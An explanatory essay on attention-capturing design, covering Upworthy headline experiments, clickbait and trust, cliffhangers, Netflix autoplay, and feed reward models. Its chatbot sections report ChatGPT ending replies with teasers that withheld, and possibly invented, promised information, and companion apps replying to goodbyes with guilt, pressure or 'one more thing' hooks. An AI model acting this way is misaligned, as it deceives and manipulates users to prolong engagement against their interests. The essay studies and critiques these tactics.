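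The researchers scored each headline for concreteness, or how easily a reader can picture what it describes. They used a dictionary of some 40,000 English words that people had rated for concreteness. "Tomato" scores 5, the maximum, "sound" scores 3.7 and "idea" scores 1.62. The researchers gave all names of people, places and organizations a 5. A headline's score is the average over its words, leaving out most of the very common ones. When 176 people rated 320 of the headlines, their average ratings correlated with the computed scores at 0.61, so the score is a usable but rough substitute for human judgement.

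The researchers compared headlines only if they had appeared with the same image, which left 8,977 tests containing 35,910 headlines. They had registered their hypotheses and methods with the journal before running the main analysis. The fitted model gives the effect of making a headline more concrete by two standard deviations:

effect = 0.168 − 0.058 × (average concreteness of the headlines in the test)

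The effect is in log-odds, so when only about 1% of people click, an effect of 0.05 means roughly 5% more clicks. The equation equals zero at an average concreteness of about 2.9, where making the headline more concrete should make no difference. Adding detail helps below that point and hurts above it.

Near that point, the effect could not be distinguished from zero. More concrete headlines did significantly better in the 8.7% of tests where the average was below 2.58, and significantly worse in the 50.9% where it was above 3.06. In the remaining 40% or so, concreteness had no detectable effect. Upworthy's writers were already famous for withholding information, but they would more often have gained clicks by withholding more of it than by withholding less.

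They wouldn't have gained many clicks. In the vaguest test in the archive, the model predicts that 0.91% of people would click on a more concrete headline and 0.86% on a less concrete one, a difference of 50 clicks per 100,000 people. In the most concrete test, it predicts 1.06% for the more concrete headline and 1.17% for the less concrete one, a difference of 110 per 100,000. In a test of average concreteness, the model's coefficients imply a difference of about 10 per 100,000.

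A large publisher might still care, because 110 extra clicks per 100,000 views would come to 55,000 if 50 million people each saw a link once. But an editor couldn't use concreteness to reliably pick the winner of any one test, because its effect varied widely between tests, with a standard deviation of 0.37, more than four times the largest average effect the model predicts.

### What the archive can't settle

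The study measured wording and did not survey Upworthy's visitors about their curiosity. Concreteness is also an imperfect guide to how much a headline withholds. The name in "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family" would get the maximum concreteness score of 5, although Koechley complained that nobody knew who Zach was. "Baby" is an easy word to picture, but the title that used it left out what happened to the baby. The Washington Post's headline about the swallowed object mentions people and body parts but withholds what most readers want to know.

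Random assignment shows that one headline attracted more clicks than another, but not which of the differences between them was responsible. An editor who makes a headline vaguer may also make it shorter, angrier or more personal. *The Language That Drives Engagement* (Banerjee and Urminsky, 2025) uses text analysis of thousands of Upworthy's experiments to measure cognitive, motivational, emotional and grammatical features that might affect engagement. *Linguistic effects on news headline success* (Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues, 2023) similarly compares the language of different headlines for the same article. Concreteness is one of many candidate explanations in this work, and a curiosity gap is only one of the reasons a rewritten headline might attract more clicks.

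Negative language can also attract clicks. Robertson, a researcher who studied it in Upworthy's data, told PsyPost (*A particular type of language boosts online news consumption study suggests*) that its effect lasted throughout the period. But clicks on stories in general fell over time, which Robertson takes as a sign that Upworthy's style worked best while it was new. Facebook also began showing fewer clickbait headlines during these years, which may have changed who visited Upworthy.

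Upworthy's visitors were already on a site known for this kind of headline, so they may have liked it more than most people do. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias acknowledge that this could explain why so few of the tests were too vague and so many too concrete. Upworthy's writers were also learning from experience, so they probably stopped trying headlines they expected to fail. The archive is good evidence that the same change in wording can raise clicks in one place and lower them in another, but much weaker evidence about the best level of vagueness for a newspaper in 2026.

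### What it costs in trust

A headline can attract clicks and still make people think less of the article or its publisher. In an experiment published in November 2026, Vijaykumar (*The clickbait paradox*) showed 203 adults mock social media posts. True and false posts each appeared in both clickbait and plain styles. Participants rated how likely they were to like, comment on or share each post, and how truthful and credible it seemed.

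Participants were unlikely to engage with any of the posts, and even less likely to engage with the clickbait. They also found clickbait less truthful and less credible. The drop was larger for accurate posts than for false ones, perhaps partly because people already rated false posts lower, which left less room for those ratings to fall. Even so, careful publishers that use clickbait to draw attention to good reporting would lose more credibility than publishers of false stories.

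People who knew less about how news works were more likely to find clickbait credible, and engagement fell mostly among those who knew more. If that holds outside the experiment, clickbait will tend to put off a publisher's more discerning readers and keep the others.

A review of earlier studies, cited by Jung and colleagues, concluded that clickbait has a broadly negative but small effect on how audiences see the news. AdNews' *Trust in news is being eroded by clickbait headlines* (2026) describes an Australian study in which 55 adults recorded content they found false, misleading or untrustworthy, and mainstream outlets with clickbait-style headlines were among the sources they named most often. Because the researchers had asked them to look for such content, the study is better evidence of what people consider misleading than of how much of it they normally notice. Researchers at a university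 in Hyderabad found that readers also spend less time on articles with clickbait headlines, according to IIITH's *The Importance of An Honest Headline* (2026).

### Why people click on headlines they say they dislike

Vijaykumar's participants preferred the plain posts, while in about half of Upworthy's tests the less concrete headlines tended to get more clicks. Both results can be true because Upworthy counted clicks, which are private, while Vijaykumar asked about liking, commenting and sharing, which other people can see. Someone might open an article about a celebrity's mysterious illness but not want their colleagues to know.

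Sharing an article doesn't mean that someone has read it. Wasike cites a finding that people share 75% of the news links they post on social media without clicking on them. Jung and colleagues analysed more than 4,400 Facebook posts from ten news organizations and found that posts with unusual punctuation or stock clickbait phrases tended to get more likes, comments and shares, while posts with other clickbait features tended to get fewer. The posts were about different stories, so subject matter may explain some of the differences, but the results show that actual engagement with clickbait isn't always as low as people's stated intentions suggest.

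The two kinds of study also count people differently. Suppose 1,000 people see a summary headline and 10 of them click. The editor rewrites it to leave out the main point, and now 13 click while the other 987 are slightly irritated. The clickthrough rate has risen by 30%, but if a researcher asked all 1,000 people how they felt about the new headline, the average answer would be worse than before. The clickthrough rate doesn't reflect this irritation because it records only whether people clicked.

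Asking people whether they would want to read something may also change their answer, because a questionnaire makes them stop and consider it in a way that scrolling past a sidebar doesn't. In Hsee and Ruan's experiment with unpleasant pictures, people who first had to predict how they would feel clicked to see fewer of them. If headlines work similarly, the questionnaire more closely reflects people's considered preferences, while the clickthrough rate better predicts what they will do when they aren't asked first.

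## Cliffhangers, autoplay and chatbot teasers

In March 1980 the American soap opera *Dallas* ended its season with an unseen attacker shooting its villain, J.R. Ewing, and viewers waited eight months to learn who had done it. This is a cliffhanger, a break at a point where an important question is still unanswered. A cliffhanger works on people at the point where they would otherwise leave, whereas a curiosity gap headline works on people who haven't decided whether to read.

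Starting a second episode is better evidence of what someone likes than clicking on a headline, because the viewer has already seen the first episode, while the reader can only guess how good the article is. But the episode's writer has had an hour to make the viewer care about an unanswered question, while a headline writer has a dozen words. The end of an episode is also one of the few moments when a viewer might naturally think about going to bed, and a cliffhanger makes it the hardest moment to stop.

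### Suspense and surprise

Economists have a model of why people enjoy waiting for answers they can't use. Ely, Frankel and Kamenica (2015), in *Suspense and Surprise*, propose that people get entertainment from changes in what they believe. There is more suspense when beliefs are likely to change a lot in the next period, and more surprise when they have just changed a lot. If μ is the probability the viewer gives to each possible outcome, the basic version is:

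suspense = √( E[ Σ (μ_next − μ_now)² ] )

surprise = √( Σ (μ_now − μ_before)² )

The sums run over the possible outcomes, and E is the average over everything the next period might reveal.

Suppose a courtroom drama cuts to the credits as the jury foreman stands up to read the verdict. The viewer thinks "guilty" and "not guilty" are equally likely. The verdict will move the probability of each by 0.5, one up and one down. Each change squared is 0.25, the two squares add up to 0.5, and the square root of that is 0.71. The table compares this ending with two others.

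| Viewer's probability of "guilty" | Next episode | Suspense at the break | Surprise afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Gives the verdict | 0.71 | 0.71 either way |
| 90% | Gives the verdict | 0.42 | 0.14 if guilty, 1.27 if not |
| 50% | Postpones the verdict | 0 | 0 |

When the viewer is fairly sure of a guilty verdict, there is less suspense but a chance of a much bigger surprise. The model differs from the information-gap formula, in which discomfort depends on how uncertain people are now, in the last row. The viewer there is as uncertain as in the first row but expects to learn nothing, so there is no suspense. On this view, a cliffhanger needs an answer that people expect to get soon.

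*Expectations about future learning influence moment-to-moment feelings of suspense* (Li, Bramley and Gureckis, 2021) tested the definition with a game based on blackjack, and the data supported it. An earlier comparison by the same group favoured it over several alternatives, including some that depend only on current uncertainty. A card game has known odds, though, while viewers of a drama have to guess what the writers will do.

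That guessing limits how often writers can use a twist. A twist is more exciting than a guilty obvious suspect, but Ely and colleagues point out that readers who expect one every time will stop believing the clues. To keep surprising people, a writer must sometimes use the dull ending. They suspect that competition for audiences makes this harder. Cliffhangers could lose their effect in a similar way, because viewers of a series that keeps postponing its verdicts learn to expect the last row of the table. It is unclear how fast real viewers learn this, since the model assumes that they update their beliefs perfectly.

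Ely and colleagues' model treats suspense as a pleasure, whereas Loewenstein's theory treats an open question as a deprivation. Either could keep someone watching. If suspense is a pleasure, a service that maximizes it is giving people something they enjoy, at least until they run short of time. Ely and colleagues concede that in their basic model a longer story is always better, which they call unappealing because a novel or a game can be too long. They address this by weighing the audience's lost time against the enjoyment. A service that earns more when people watch longer doesn't bear that loss.

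### Unfinished tasks

A popular explanation of cliffhangers is the Zeigarnik effect, the idea that people remember unfinished tasks better than finished ones. In 1927 the psychologist Bluma Zeigarnik gave people about 20 small tasks, interrupted half of them, and reported that they recalled far more of the interrupted ones. *Interruption, recall and resumption* (Ghibellini and Meier, 2025) pooled the studies that followed and found no memory advantage for interrupted tasks.

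Part of Zeigarnik's result came from the way she calculated it. She divided the number of interrupted tasks each person recalled by the number of finished ones, then averaged the ratios. Ghibellini and Meier illustrate the problem with two hypothetical people. One recalls 8 interrupted tasks and 4 finished ones, and the other recalls 4 and 8. Their ratios are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, even though together they recalled 12 tasks of each kind. Dividing the average number of interrupted tasks recalled by the average number of finished ones avoids this problem, and reduces Zeigarnik's figure from 1.90 to 1.61. Across the 37 other publications that allow the calculation, the ratio is 0.99.

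The ratio varied by condition. It was 1.07 when experimenters created a relaxed atmosphere and 0.88 when they presented the tasks as a test of ability. Watching television is presumably closer to the relaxed condition, but a 7% advantage would hardly explain why people come back to a series.

The urge to resume interrupted tasks has held up better. In 1928 Maria Ovsiankina found that people tended to return to such tasks unprompted, a tendency now called the Ovsiankina effect. Across 21 publications, people resumed about 67% of the time. In the largest study, 875 people playing the online puzzle game Bejeweled saw a fake network error with instructions to wait 60 seconds, and about 74% went back to the game.

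Ghibellini and Meier compare the 67% with a chance rate of 50%, which is the wrong baseline because someone alone in a room with a half-finished jigsaw puzzle may finish it just because there is nothing else to do. They admit that a proper baseline is hard to calculate and treat the figure as indicative. The experiments in which people resumed the old task despite having an interesting new one are more convincing.

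People may not need to remember a task to resume it. In one experiment, some patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, which causes severe amnesia, went back to a puzzle they couldn't recall starting. They had 20 minutes to fill, so boredom is again a possible reason.

If these results apply to stories, a cliffhanger should work best when the next episode is available immediately, because the open question may not stay in people's minds for a week. A summer of press speculation reminded *Dallas* viewers of the question. But the comparison is loose, because the participants were trying to solve the puzzles themselves, while a viewer can only wait for someone else to finish the story.

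### Autoplay

Streaming services have reduced the wait to a few seconds. When an episode on Netflix reaches its credits, a button for the next one appears, and if the viewer does nothing for five seconds, the next episode starts. This feature, autoplay, is on by default. With autoplay off, the button still appears, but the viewer has to press it.

In *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay*, Schaffner and colleagues (2024) measured how much difference autoplay makes. They recruited 76 Americans who watched Netflix at least three times a week and randomly assigned half of them to turn autoplay off. A browser extension checked that they kept to the setting. After 10 to 17 days, participants requested their viewing records from Netflix and shared them with the researchers, who could then compare the study period with the six months before it.

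Turning autoplay off reduced viewing by an average of 21 minutes a day and made sessions 17 minutes shorter. It added about 24 seconds to the gap between one item and the next. Even five such gaps in an evening add up to only two minutes, so people must have been stopping earlier. The time between sessions didn't change, so they didn't make up for the lost viewing by coming back sooner.

Schaffner explains in a University of Chicago article that platforms remove friction so that people have few opportunities to turn away from what they are passively doing. Without autoplay, viewers only have to press a button to continue. If that was enough to cut viewing by 21 minutes a day, they can't have wanted those minutes very badly. Some of the minutes may have gone unwatched, because autoplay keeps running when someone falls asleep or leaves the room, and Netflix's records still count the episode.

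The participants knew which setting they had, and being told to turn autoplay off may have made them think about how much they watched. The study was small and short. It excluded anyone who had previously turned autoplay off, which probably removed the people who disliked it most. Participants disagreed about whether autoplay's convenience was worth its effect on their viewing, but they didn't know the study's results when they gave their opinions.

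The experiment also didn't compare episodes with and without cliffhangers, so we can't tell how much of the extra viewing came from suspense and how much from inertia. A streaming service could find out by ending the same episode just before the verdict for some viewers and just after it for others, with autoplay on for some of each group and off for the rest. If suspense matters most, viewers who haven't seen the verdict should continue to the next episode almost as often with autoplay off as with it on.

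### Paying for the next episode

Apps such as ReelShort and DramaBox offer short vertical dramas, made for phone screens, in episodes of a minute or two. The first several episodes are usually free. After that, viewers can typically unlock more with coins bought in advance, by watching advertisements or by subscribing. Viewers who pay by the episode therefore have to pay at a cliffhanger to find out what happens next.

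Suppose a series has 60 episodes, with the first 10 free and the rest 40 cents each. The whole story costs $20 and lasts about as long as a film. A viewer who would pay at most $8 for it would refuse a $20 charge at the start, but the app charges her 40 cents at a time. After 40 payments she has spent $16, and the ending costs only $4 more. If she now cares enough about the ending to pay $4 for it, carrying on is sensible. Each payment may have been worth it when she made it, but by the end she has paid more than double what she would have agreed to at the start.

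A payment is still better evidence than a click that a reader wants the story. In the card game described earlier, players rarely paid even 5 pence to see what they had missed. A price high enough to deter the idly curious should leave mainly people who care about the story, although charging in coins makes the price harder to see. But the seller chooses to ask for payment at the moment of greatest suspense, whereas someone who buys a novel decides what it is worth before the suspense begins.

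### ChatGPT's teaser endings

Serial dramas need a story to create suspense, but a chatbot can add an unanswered question to a reply about almost anything. MediaCat UK's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait* describes a Reddit discussion of 7 March 2026 in which users shared examples from ChatGPT. When one user asked about the wolf cut, a shaggy 1970s-style haircut, ChatGPT ended its reply by mentioning "one very specific mistake stylists make" that could ruin the cut, without saying what it was. It offered to reveal a "life changing hack" to another user.

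Many chatbots end their replies with an offer of more help, and most of these offers are harmless. If the reply had ended "I can also list the products that suit this cut", the user would have known what the offer was and could easily have declined it. The teaser works like a curiosity gap headline because ChatGPT withheld the mistake when it could have named it in the same sentence.

The mistake that the teaser promised to name may also not have existed. Newspapers normally write a headline after the article, but a language model writes the teaser before the answer, and the answer may not yet be determined. Some users complained that the promised information didn't exist or that ChatGPT never gave it to them. If so, the teasers deceived users as well as withholding information from them.

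MediaCat UK thought ChatGPT's teasers were meant to increase engagement, which would make ChatGPT more attractive to advertisers. OpenAI did not respond to MediaCat UK's request for comment. On 16 March, OpenAI (2026) announced in its release notes an update to GPT-5.3 Instant, one of the models in ChatGPT, that "reduces teaser-style phrasing", such as "If you want…" and "You'll never believe…". It did not explain where the phrasing had come from.

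Some people blamed the teasers on reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for certain outputs. *Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon*, a personal post by a researcher about to join the AI safety organization Apollo Research, argues that they probably came from the system prompt, the instructions a company places ahead of the user's conversation. Without a system prompt, the researcher asked several GPT-5 models "How can I rake my yard?", a question that had often produced teasers on the ChatGPT website. None of the 450 answers contained one, and neither did any of 864 answers to a random selection of general questions. The website still produced teasers for the yard question on 16 March but not on 17 March, and the behaviour seemed to have started and stopped in several models at once. The researcher thought this pointed to the system prompt, which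 is much quicker to change than a model's training.

The test does show that these models rarely or never produced teasers when answering single questions without a system prompt. The yard question produced no teasers in 450 runs, so its true rate is probably below 0.7%. The general test is weaker evidence about ChatGPT than its 864 answers suggest, because 372 of them came from Google and Anthropic models and only 126 from the GPT-5.3 chat model.

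It doesn't rule out a role for training. The researcher couldn't make the direct comparison, which was to run the same models with and without ChatGPT's actual system prompt. If OpenAI had trained a model with such a prompt in place, the model could have learned to write teasers only when the prompt was present. According to the post, something learned in training may have made the behaviour easy to trigger. Without any system prompt, two of the smaller OpenAI models offered to do related work in 57% and 71% of their answers, and a minor instruction would be enough to turn such an offer into a teaser.

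The timing is also less clear than the post suggests. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), which announced the model on 3 March, compares the new model's answers with its predecessor's. Asked about a baseball signing, the older model's answer ended with an offer to explain whether the deal "quietly undermines" competition in the sport. The newer model's answer included an offer to explain why the offseason had felt quiet, calling this "an interesting signal". Both offers are mild and begin with "If you want". A weaker form of this kind of teaser therefore existed in two models before the Reddit discussion, and whatever changed in March may have exaggerated it. OpenAI had described a January update as a change to the system prompt, but it described the 16 March update only as an update to GPT-5.3 Instant.

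Even if the system prompt caused the teasers, that wouldn't show whether OpenAI was optimizing for engagement. A company can A/B test system prompts as easily as headlines and keep the one that gets more replies. It could also write a prompt that asks for helpful follow-ups and get teasers by accident.

### Companion apps that answer a goodbye

A chatbot can often detect when a user is about to leave because people say goodbye to it, whereas a scriptwriter has to predict where the audience is likely to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) searched three sets of chatbot conversations and found that users said goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of them. Among the longest conversations, more than half included a farewell.

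They then tested six companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, played the user, exchanged four messages with the chatbot and said goodbye, 200 times for each app. In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used emotional tactics to keep the user, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did. Most of the replies that used such tactics relied on guilt or pressure. Only 15.5% used a curiosity hook, holding out some benefit for staying, such as a selfie the user might like to see. That is about 6% of all the goodbyes in those five apps, so the hook was fairly rare.

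It was also the most effective. In an experiment, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with a chatbot called Jessie and then said goodbye. Jessie gave one of six replies, chosen at random, and participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to 10 minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people each read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to quit (0–100) |
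|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Wants to say "one more thing" before the user goes | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Asks if the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Begs the user to stay | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

The hook kept people for an extra 82 seconds on average. Some of that time was built in, because users had to reply to hear the "one more thing", which Jessie could have just told them, as with the wolf cut. Their replies averaged about five words and typically asked what it was.

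De Freitas and colleagues attribute the effect to curiosity rather than enjoyment. In a replication with 1,160 people, those who got the hook rated their curiosity at about 68 out of 100, compared with about 51 for those who got a neutral goodbye. Both groups gave about 57 when asked whether continuing would be enjoyable. It made no difference whether they had talked to Jessie for 5 minutes or 15. Because the researchers assigned the replies at random, the hook clearly raised both curiosity and the number of messages. It is less certain that the curiosity led to the messages, because people rated their feelings only after the conversation and might have inferred that they were curious from having stayed. Politeness also played a part, since about a fifth of those who replied to the hook did so courteously, which suggested they didn't want to be rude.

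People who read the hook rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but they were no more inclined to quit the app or criticize it to others. They never found out what the "one more thing" was, and might have judged the hook more harshly if it had turned out to be nothing. Begging and grabbing made people much more inclined to quit. A company that A/B tested these replies and counted both messages and cancellations would probably drop the begging and keep the hook.

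## Feeds with unpredictable rewards

A cliffhanger or teaser makes people curious about one particular thing. A TikTok or Instagram feed usually doesn't, but people keep scrolling, often past a long run of dull posts.

A popular explanation compares the feed to a slot machine. In South China Morning Post's *How infinite scrolling* (2026), the forensic psychologist Matteo Parissi says that any swipe might bring something rewarding, and that anticipating good content matters more for dopamine than the content itself. He thinks this is why people keep scrolling through mediocre content. Good posts do arrive unpredictably, but it is much less certain that this unpredictability keeps people swiping or affects them as gambling does.

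### Reinforcement schedules

A reinforcement schedule is the rule that links an animal's actions to its rewards. On a ratio schedule, rewards depend on the number of actions, so a rat might get a food pellet for every tenth press of a lever. On an interval schedule, a reward becomes available after some time has passed, and the next press collects it.

A variable-ratio schedule gives a reward after an unpredictable number of lever presses, with a fixed average. A rat might get one pellet after 2 presses and the next after 23. Animals on these schedules tend to press quickly and steadily, and they are slow to give up when the rewards stop, perhaps because they have gone long stretches without a reward before. Slot machines pay out on roughly this kind of schedule.

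Scrolling through a feed looks similar, because the more posts people swipe past, the more good ones they find. Infinite scroll makes each attempt very easy. Filipek (2025) defines it as a design that loads new content automatically as the user moves down the page, and notes that developers originally meant it to improve the user's experience. Infinite scroll removes the "next page" button, which gave users an obvious place to stop.

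Pull-to-refresh, in which the user drags the screen down to check for new posts, can be closer to an interval schedule. If the feed shows only friends' posts in chronological order, checking it twenty times in five minutes brings no more new posts than checking once at the end. But if software picks the posts, each pull can bring a fresh selection, so more pulls can bring more rewards.

Notifications show users that something has arrived, but often not what it is. "Anna commented on your photo" leaves out the comment, which the user has to tap to read. The European Parliament's *New EU rules needed to make digital platforms less addictive* lists endless scrolling, pull-to-refresh and push notifications among addictive design features.

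### Learning from surprises

A reward prediction error is the difference between the reward someone gets and the reward they expected. In the simplest learning model, each error moves the next expectation part of the way towards what has just happened:

new expectation = old expectation + α × (reward − old expectation)

The learning rate, α (alpha), lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a user expects 2 units of enjoyment from each post, α is 0.2, and the next four posts are worth 0, 0, 10 and 0.

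| Post | Enjoyment | Prediction error | New expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −2.00 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 0 | −1.60 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 10 | +8.72 | 3.02 |
| 4 | 0 | −3.02 | 2.42 |

Three of the four posts were worthless, but the user now expects more from the next one than at the start. Over a longer run, the model doesn't support the slot-machine explanation, even though this early rise seems to. If one post in five is worth 10 and the rest are worth nothing, the user's expectation will hover around the average of 2. It would be the same if every post were worth exactly 2. So in this model, people have no more reason to scroll through an unpredictable feed than through a steady one.

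In the model, unpredictability is attractive in itself only with an added assumption, such as that people learn more from good surprises than from disappointments. If α is 0.3 when a post is better than expected and 0.1 when it is worse, the expectation for the unpredictable feed hovers around 4.3, more than twice the posts' average value, while the expectation for the steady feed stays at 2.

### Two reasons to keep scrolling

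People may keep scrolling because they have learned that it occasionally brings something good, or because they want to know what the next post is. The second reason is non-instrumental information seeking, since most people scrolling in bed have no decision that depends on the next post. The two explanations predict different effects if a platform changed its feed.

| Change to the feed | If people have learned that scrolling pays | If people want to know what comes next |
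|---|---|---|
| The app previews the next few posts | They skip to the good ones and carry on | They have less reason to swipe |
| All posts are equally good, but their subjects are a surprise | They carry on if the average is as high as before | They carry on if they wonder about the subjects |
| Posts are good, but people know exactly what is coming | They carry on | They lose interest |
| Posts become dull but remain unpredictable | They gradually stop | They carry on for longer |

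Previews would be the easiest change to make, but their results would be the hardest to interpret, because previews also save people from opening posts they wouldn't have liked. A feed of known favourites would be a cleaner test. People play the same albums over and over, so curiosity is clearly not the only reason they keep listening. But few people would scroll through yesterday's feed again, even though they know it has some good posts. Those posts may also be less enjoyable the second time, so an experiment would need items that people like as much when they see them again.

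Gambling research gives some support to the idea that people want to resolve the uncertainty. The Centre for Gambling Research at UBC, psychologist Luke Clark's laboratory, cites work by Shen and Hsee for its view that uncertain rewards have little appeal unless people find out what they have won. A feed reveals each post immediately.

### What posting shows

The largest studies of reward learning on social media concern posting and likes, not scrolling. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (Lindström, Bellander and colleagues, 2021) analysed more than a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and three discussion forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. It treated people posting for likes like rats pressing a lever for food. In its model, posting takes effort, but waiting means missing out on likes, so people should post sooner when they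 have been getting more likes.

On Instagram, this model fitted about 70% of users better than a model without learning did. The time between posts was about 18%, or roughly eight hours, shorter when users' recent rewards had been high rather than low. On the forums, it was 8% to 18% shorter.

Likes might not have caused the difference, because someone on holiday may have both more to post and better photographs. So the researchers ran an experiment in which 176 people could post memes whenever they wanted for 25 minutes. Each post received 0 to 9 likes, supposedly from other participants, in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other. People waited about 11% longer between posts when they got fewer likes.

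This is good evidence that likes affect how often people post, but weak evidence for the slot-machine comparison it is often taken to support. The number of likes was equally unpredictable in both halves of the experiment, and only the average changed. People might have behaved the same way if they had received exactly 5 likes per post and then exactly 15. The model also makes the same basic prediction for ratio and interval schedules, so its success doesn't show that social media rewards people on a variable-ratio schedule.

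*A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* (Turner, Gunschera and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models of posting by 2,696 Twitter users. The best models combined reward learning with habit, defined here as a tendency to repeat past behaviour whatever rewards it brings. They also fitted better than Lindström and colleagues' model. Users posted again sooner after getting more likes than usual, but those who posted most often showed more signs of habit.

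Turner and colleagues also tested whether people learn at different rates from good and bad surprises, the assumption that made the unpredictable feed more attractive in the example above. A model with two learning rates performed better in their first sample, but a model with one rate performed better in the second, larger sample, whose analysis they had registered in advance. They concluded that there was little evidence for a difference in rates. This removes one of the easier explanations for why unpredictable likes would be especially attractive, at least for posting. The finding may not apply to scrolling, where rewards come every few seconds and take almost no effort.

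### Studies of scrolling

There is less research on scrolling itself. In one of the most relevant experiments, from the dissertation *Beyond Active and Passive Social Media Use*, 320 people scrolled through tweets that the researcher had selected. Less habitual scrollers were more likely to dwell on an especially interesting tweet, but how interesting a tweet was had relatively little effect on habitual scrollers. This would be surprising if heavy users scrolled mainly because good posts reward them. Habit explains the result more easily. Curiosity might also explain some of it, since someone who mainly wants to see the next tweet has little reason to linger on the current one. However, the time people spend on a tweet is a different measure from how long they keep scrolling.

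Two other projects recorded scrolling on people's own phones. *Can't Stop* (2026) describes an Android app that detected when people were scrolling on Instagram, TikTok, Facebook or YouTube Shorts. A session ended when they closed the social media app or did something else, such as opening their messages. The Android app gradually made scrolling less pleasant and measured how long people took to stop. It showed them questions only after they had stopped, to avoid interrupting the scrolling. The researchers therefore had no answers from people who kept going, whose behaviour a theory of compulsive scrolling most needs to explain.

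*Scrolling in the Deep* (2025) cites earlier work in which people described a trance-like state that came from needing to pass the time. This suggests boredom as a simpler explanation than curiosity or reward learning. A person waiting ten minutes for a bus has nothing better to do, so even a mediocre feed is worth scrolling through. *Toward a recursive process model of problematic short-form video use* proposes that autoplay and infinite scroll have stronger effects on people who are bored, tired, upset or not very committed to doing something else, and that these features should not be regarded as addictive in isolation.

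Ease of use probably matters too. Baylor University's *Why TikTok Keeps You Scrolling* (2025) describes a survey by marketing researchers James Roberts and Meredith David, in which people rated TikTok above Instagram Reels and YouTube Shorts for effortlessness, accurate recommendations and pleasant surprises. David called effortlessness "the prerequisite" for the other two to matter. The survey can't show this, because people who use an app for hours a day may find it effortless through practice. But her claim fits the Netflix experiment, in which people watched less when they had to press a button to continue. Netflix viewers know the next episode is coming, so autoplay can keep them watching without any unpredictable reward.

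### How much a feed resembles a slot machine

Clark and his colleague Martin Zack make the best case for taking the comparison seriously in *Engineered highs* (2023), a review of how uncertain rewards work in behavioural addiction. They propose that rewards may need to be both variable and frequent for such an addiction to develop. The frequency is important. Anglers can't predict their catches either, but they might wait an hour for one, whereas a slot machine or a feed delivers a new result every few seconds.

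Their argument builds on an earlier review, *Dopaminergic signalling of uncertainty and the aetiology of gambling addiction* (Zack, St. George and Clark, 2020). The laboratory's summary cites a 2003 experiment by Fiorillo and colleagues in which the dopamine response was greatest when the chance of a reward was 50%, and also when the size of the reward varied most. According to the summary, designers can also add uncertainty by varying when rewards arrive or by offering many kinds of prize. A feed does both, since a good post may come next or in ten minutes, and may be a joke, a recipe or news of a friend's engagement.

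A prerequisite isn't necessarily a sufficient cause, so Clark and Zack's proposal could be right even if most people who use feeds never have a problem with them. Evidence against it would have to come from a behavioural addiction in which the rewards were predictable or rare.

There are also important differences between a feed and a slot machine:

- A slot machine's odds are the same for everyone who plays it, while a feed uses each person's past behaviour to choose what they see.
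- The slot machine's maker sets the average payout. Nobody sets a ratio of good posts to bad ones, and a system that ranks posts by predicted engagement tries to put the best ones first. If its predictions were perfect, posts would get steadily less engaging until the next refresh.
- Gamblers lose money and may keep playing to win it back. People who scroll lose time, which no later post can return.
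- Slot machines show near misses, and celebrate "wins" that are smaller than the bet. Feeds have no obvious equivalent of either.

Personalization could make a feed more compelling than a slot machine. Someone may spend an hour on TikTok because the videos are good, rather than because the rewards are unpredictable, which is the popular explanation.

The claim that feeds affect dopamine as addictive drugs do has less support than its popularity suggests. Lindström and colleagues point out that their behavioural results can't show what happens in the brain. *Does social media use show established neurocognitive signatures of addiction?* (Gunschera, Mehrhof and colleagues, 2026) tested the claim indirectly by measuring how willing people were to work for time on TikTok. Theories of addiction predict that an addict's "wanting" grows while their "liking" stays the same or falls.

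In the first experiment, 95 people aged 18 to 27 worked to earn time on TikTok in one session and on Netflix in another. They wanted the two about equally but liked TikTok less. The gap between wanting and liking therefore came from low liking, not from the heightened wanting that the theory predicts.

The second experiment compared 122 people who agreed that they felt addicted to TikTok with 113 who did not. Those who felt addicted liked the app more than the others did, but did not want it more. The researchers then turned the app grey and silent, which made it much less enjoyable. Addicts should be slow to adjust when a reward gets worse, but the people who felt addicted were no slower than the others.

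These results count against treating heavy TikTok use as a standard addiction, but they are not decisive. The evidence for equal wanting was weak in the comparison with Netflix and weaker in the comparison between groups. Making TikTok grey and silent did not reduce wanting in the sample as a whole, so the measure may have missed some real changes. Participants also chose whether to work for a session, whereas the slot-machine comparison is about why people don't stop once they have started.

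### The Lancet Psychiatry estimate

In November 2026, a commission set up by *The Lancet Psychiatry* called on governments to treat problematic internet use as a public health issue. According to Wilkins (2026) in *Major Study Finds That the Internet, With All Its Intentionally Addictive Features*, the commission estimated that the problem affects more than 10% of the world's population, and it named infinite scroll, notifications and autoplay among the causes.

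The commission, announced in *Global action on problematic usage of the internet* (Fineberg, Demetrovics and colleagues, 2025), is a group of experts whose report presents their conclusions from existing research. It did not conduct a worldwide survey to get this figure. Researchers usually arrive at worldwide figures by pooling earlier surveys. For example, *Global Burden Of Problematic Internet Use*, a separate 2026 review, combined individual studies from earlier reviews of gaming, smartphone use, social media and other behaviours, using a method that allows the true rate to differ between studies.

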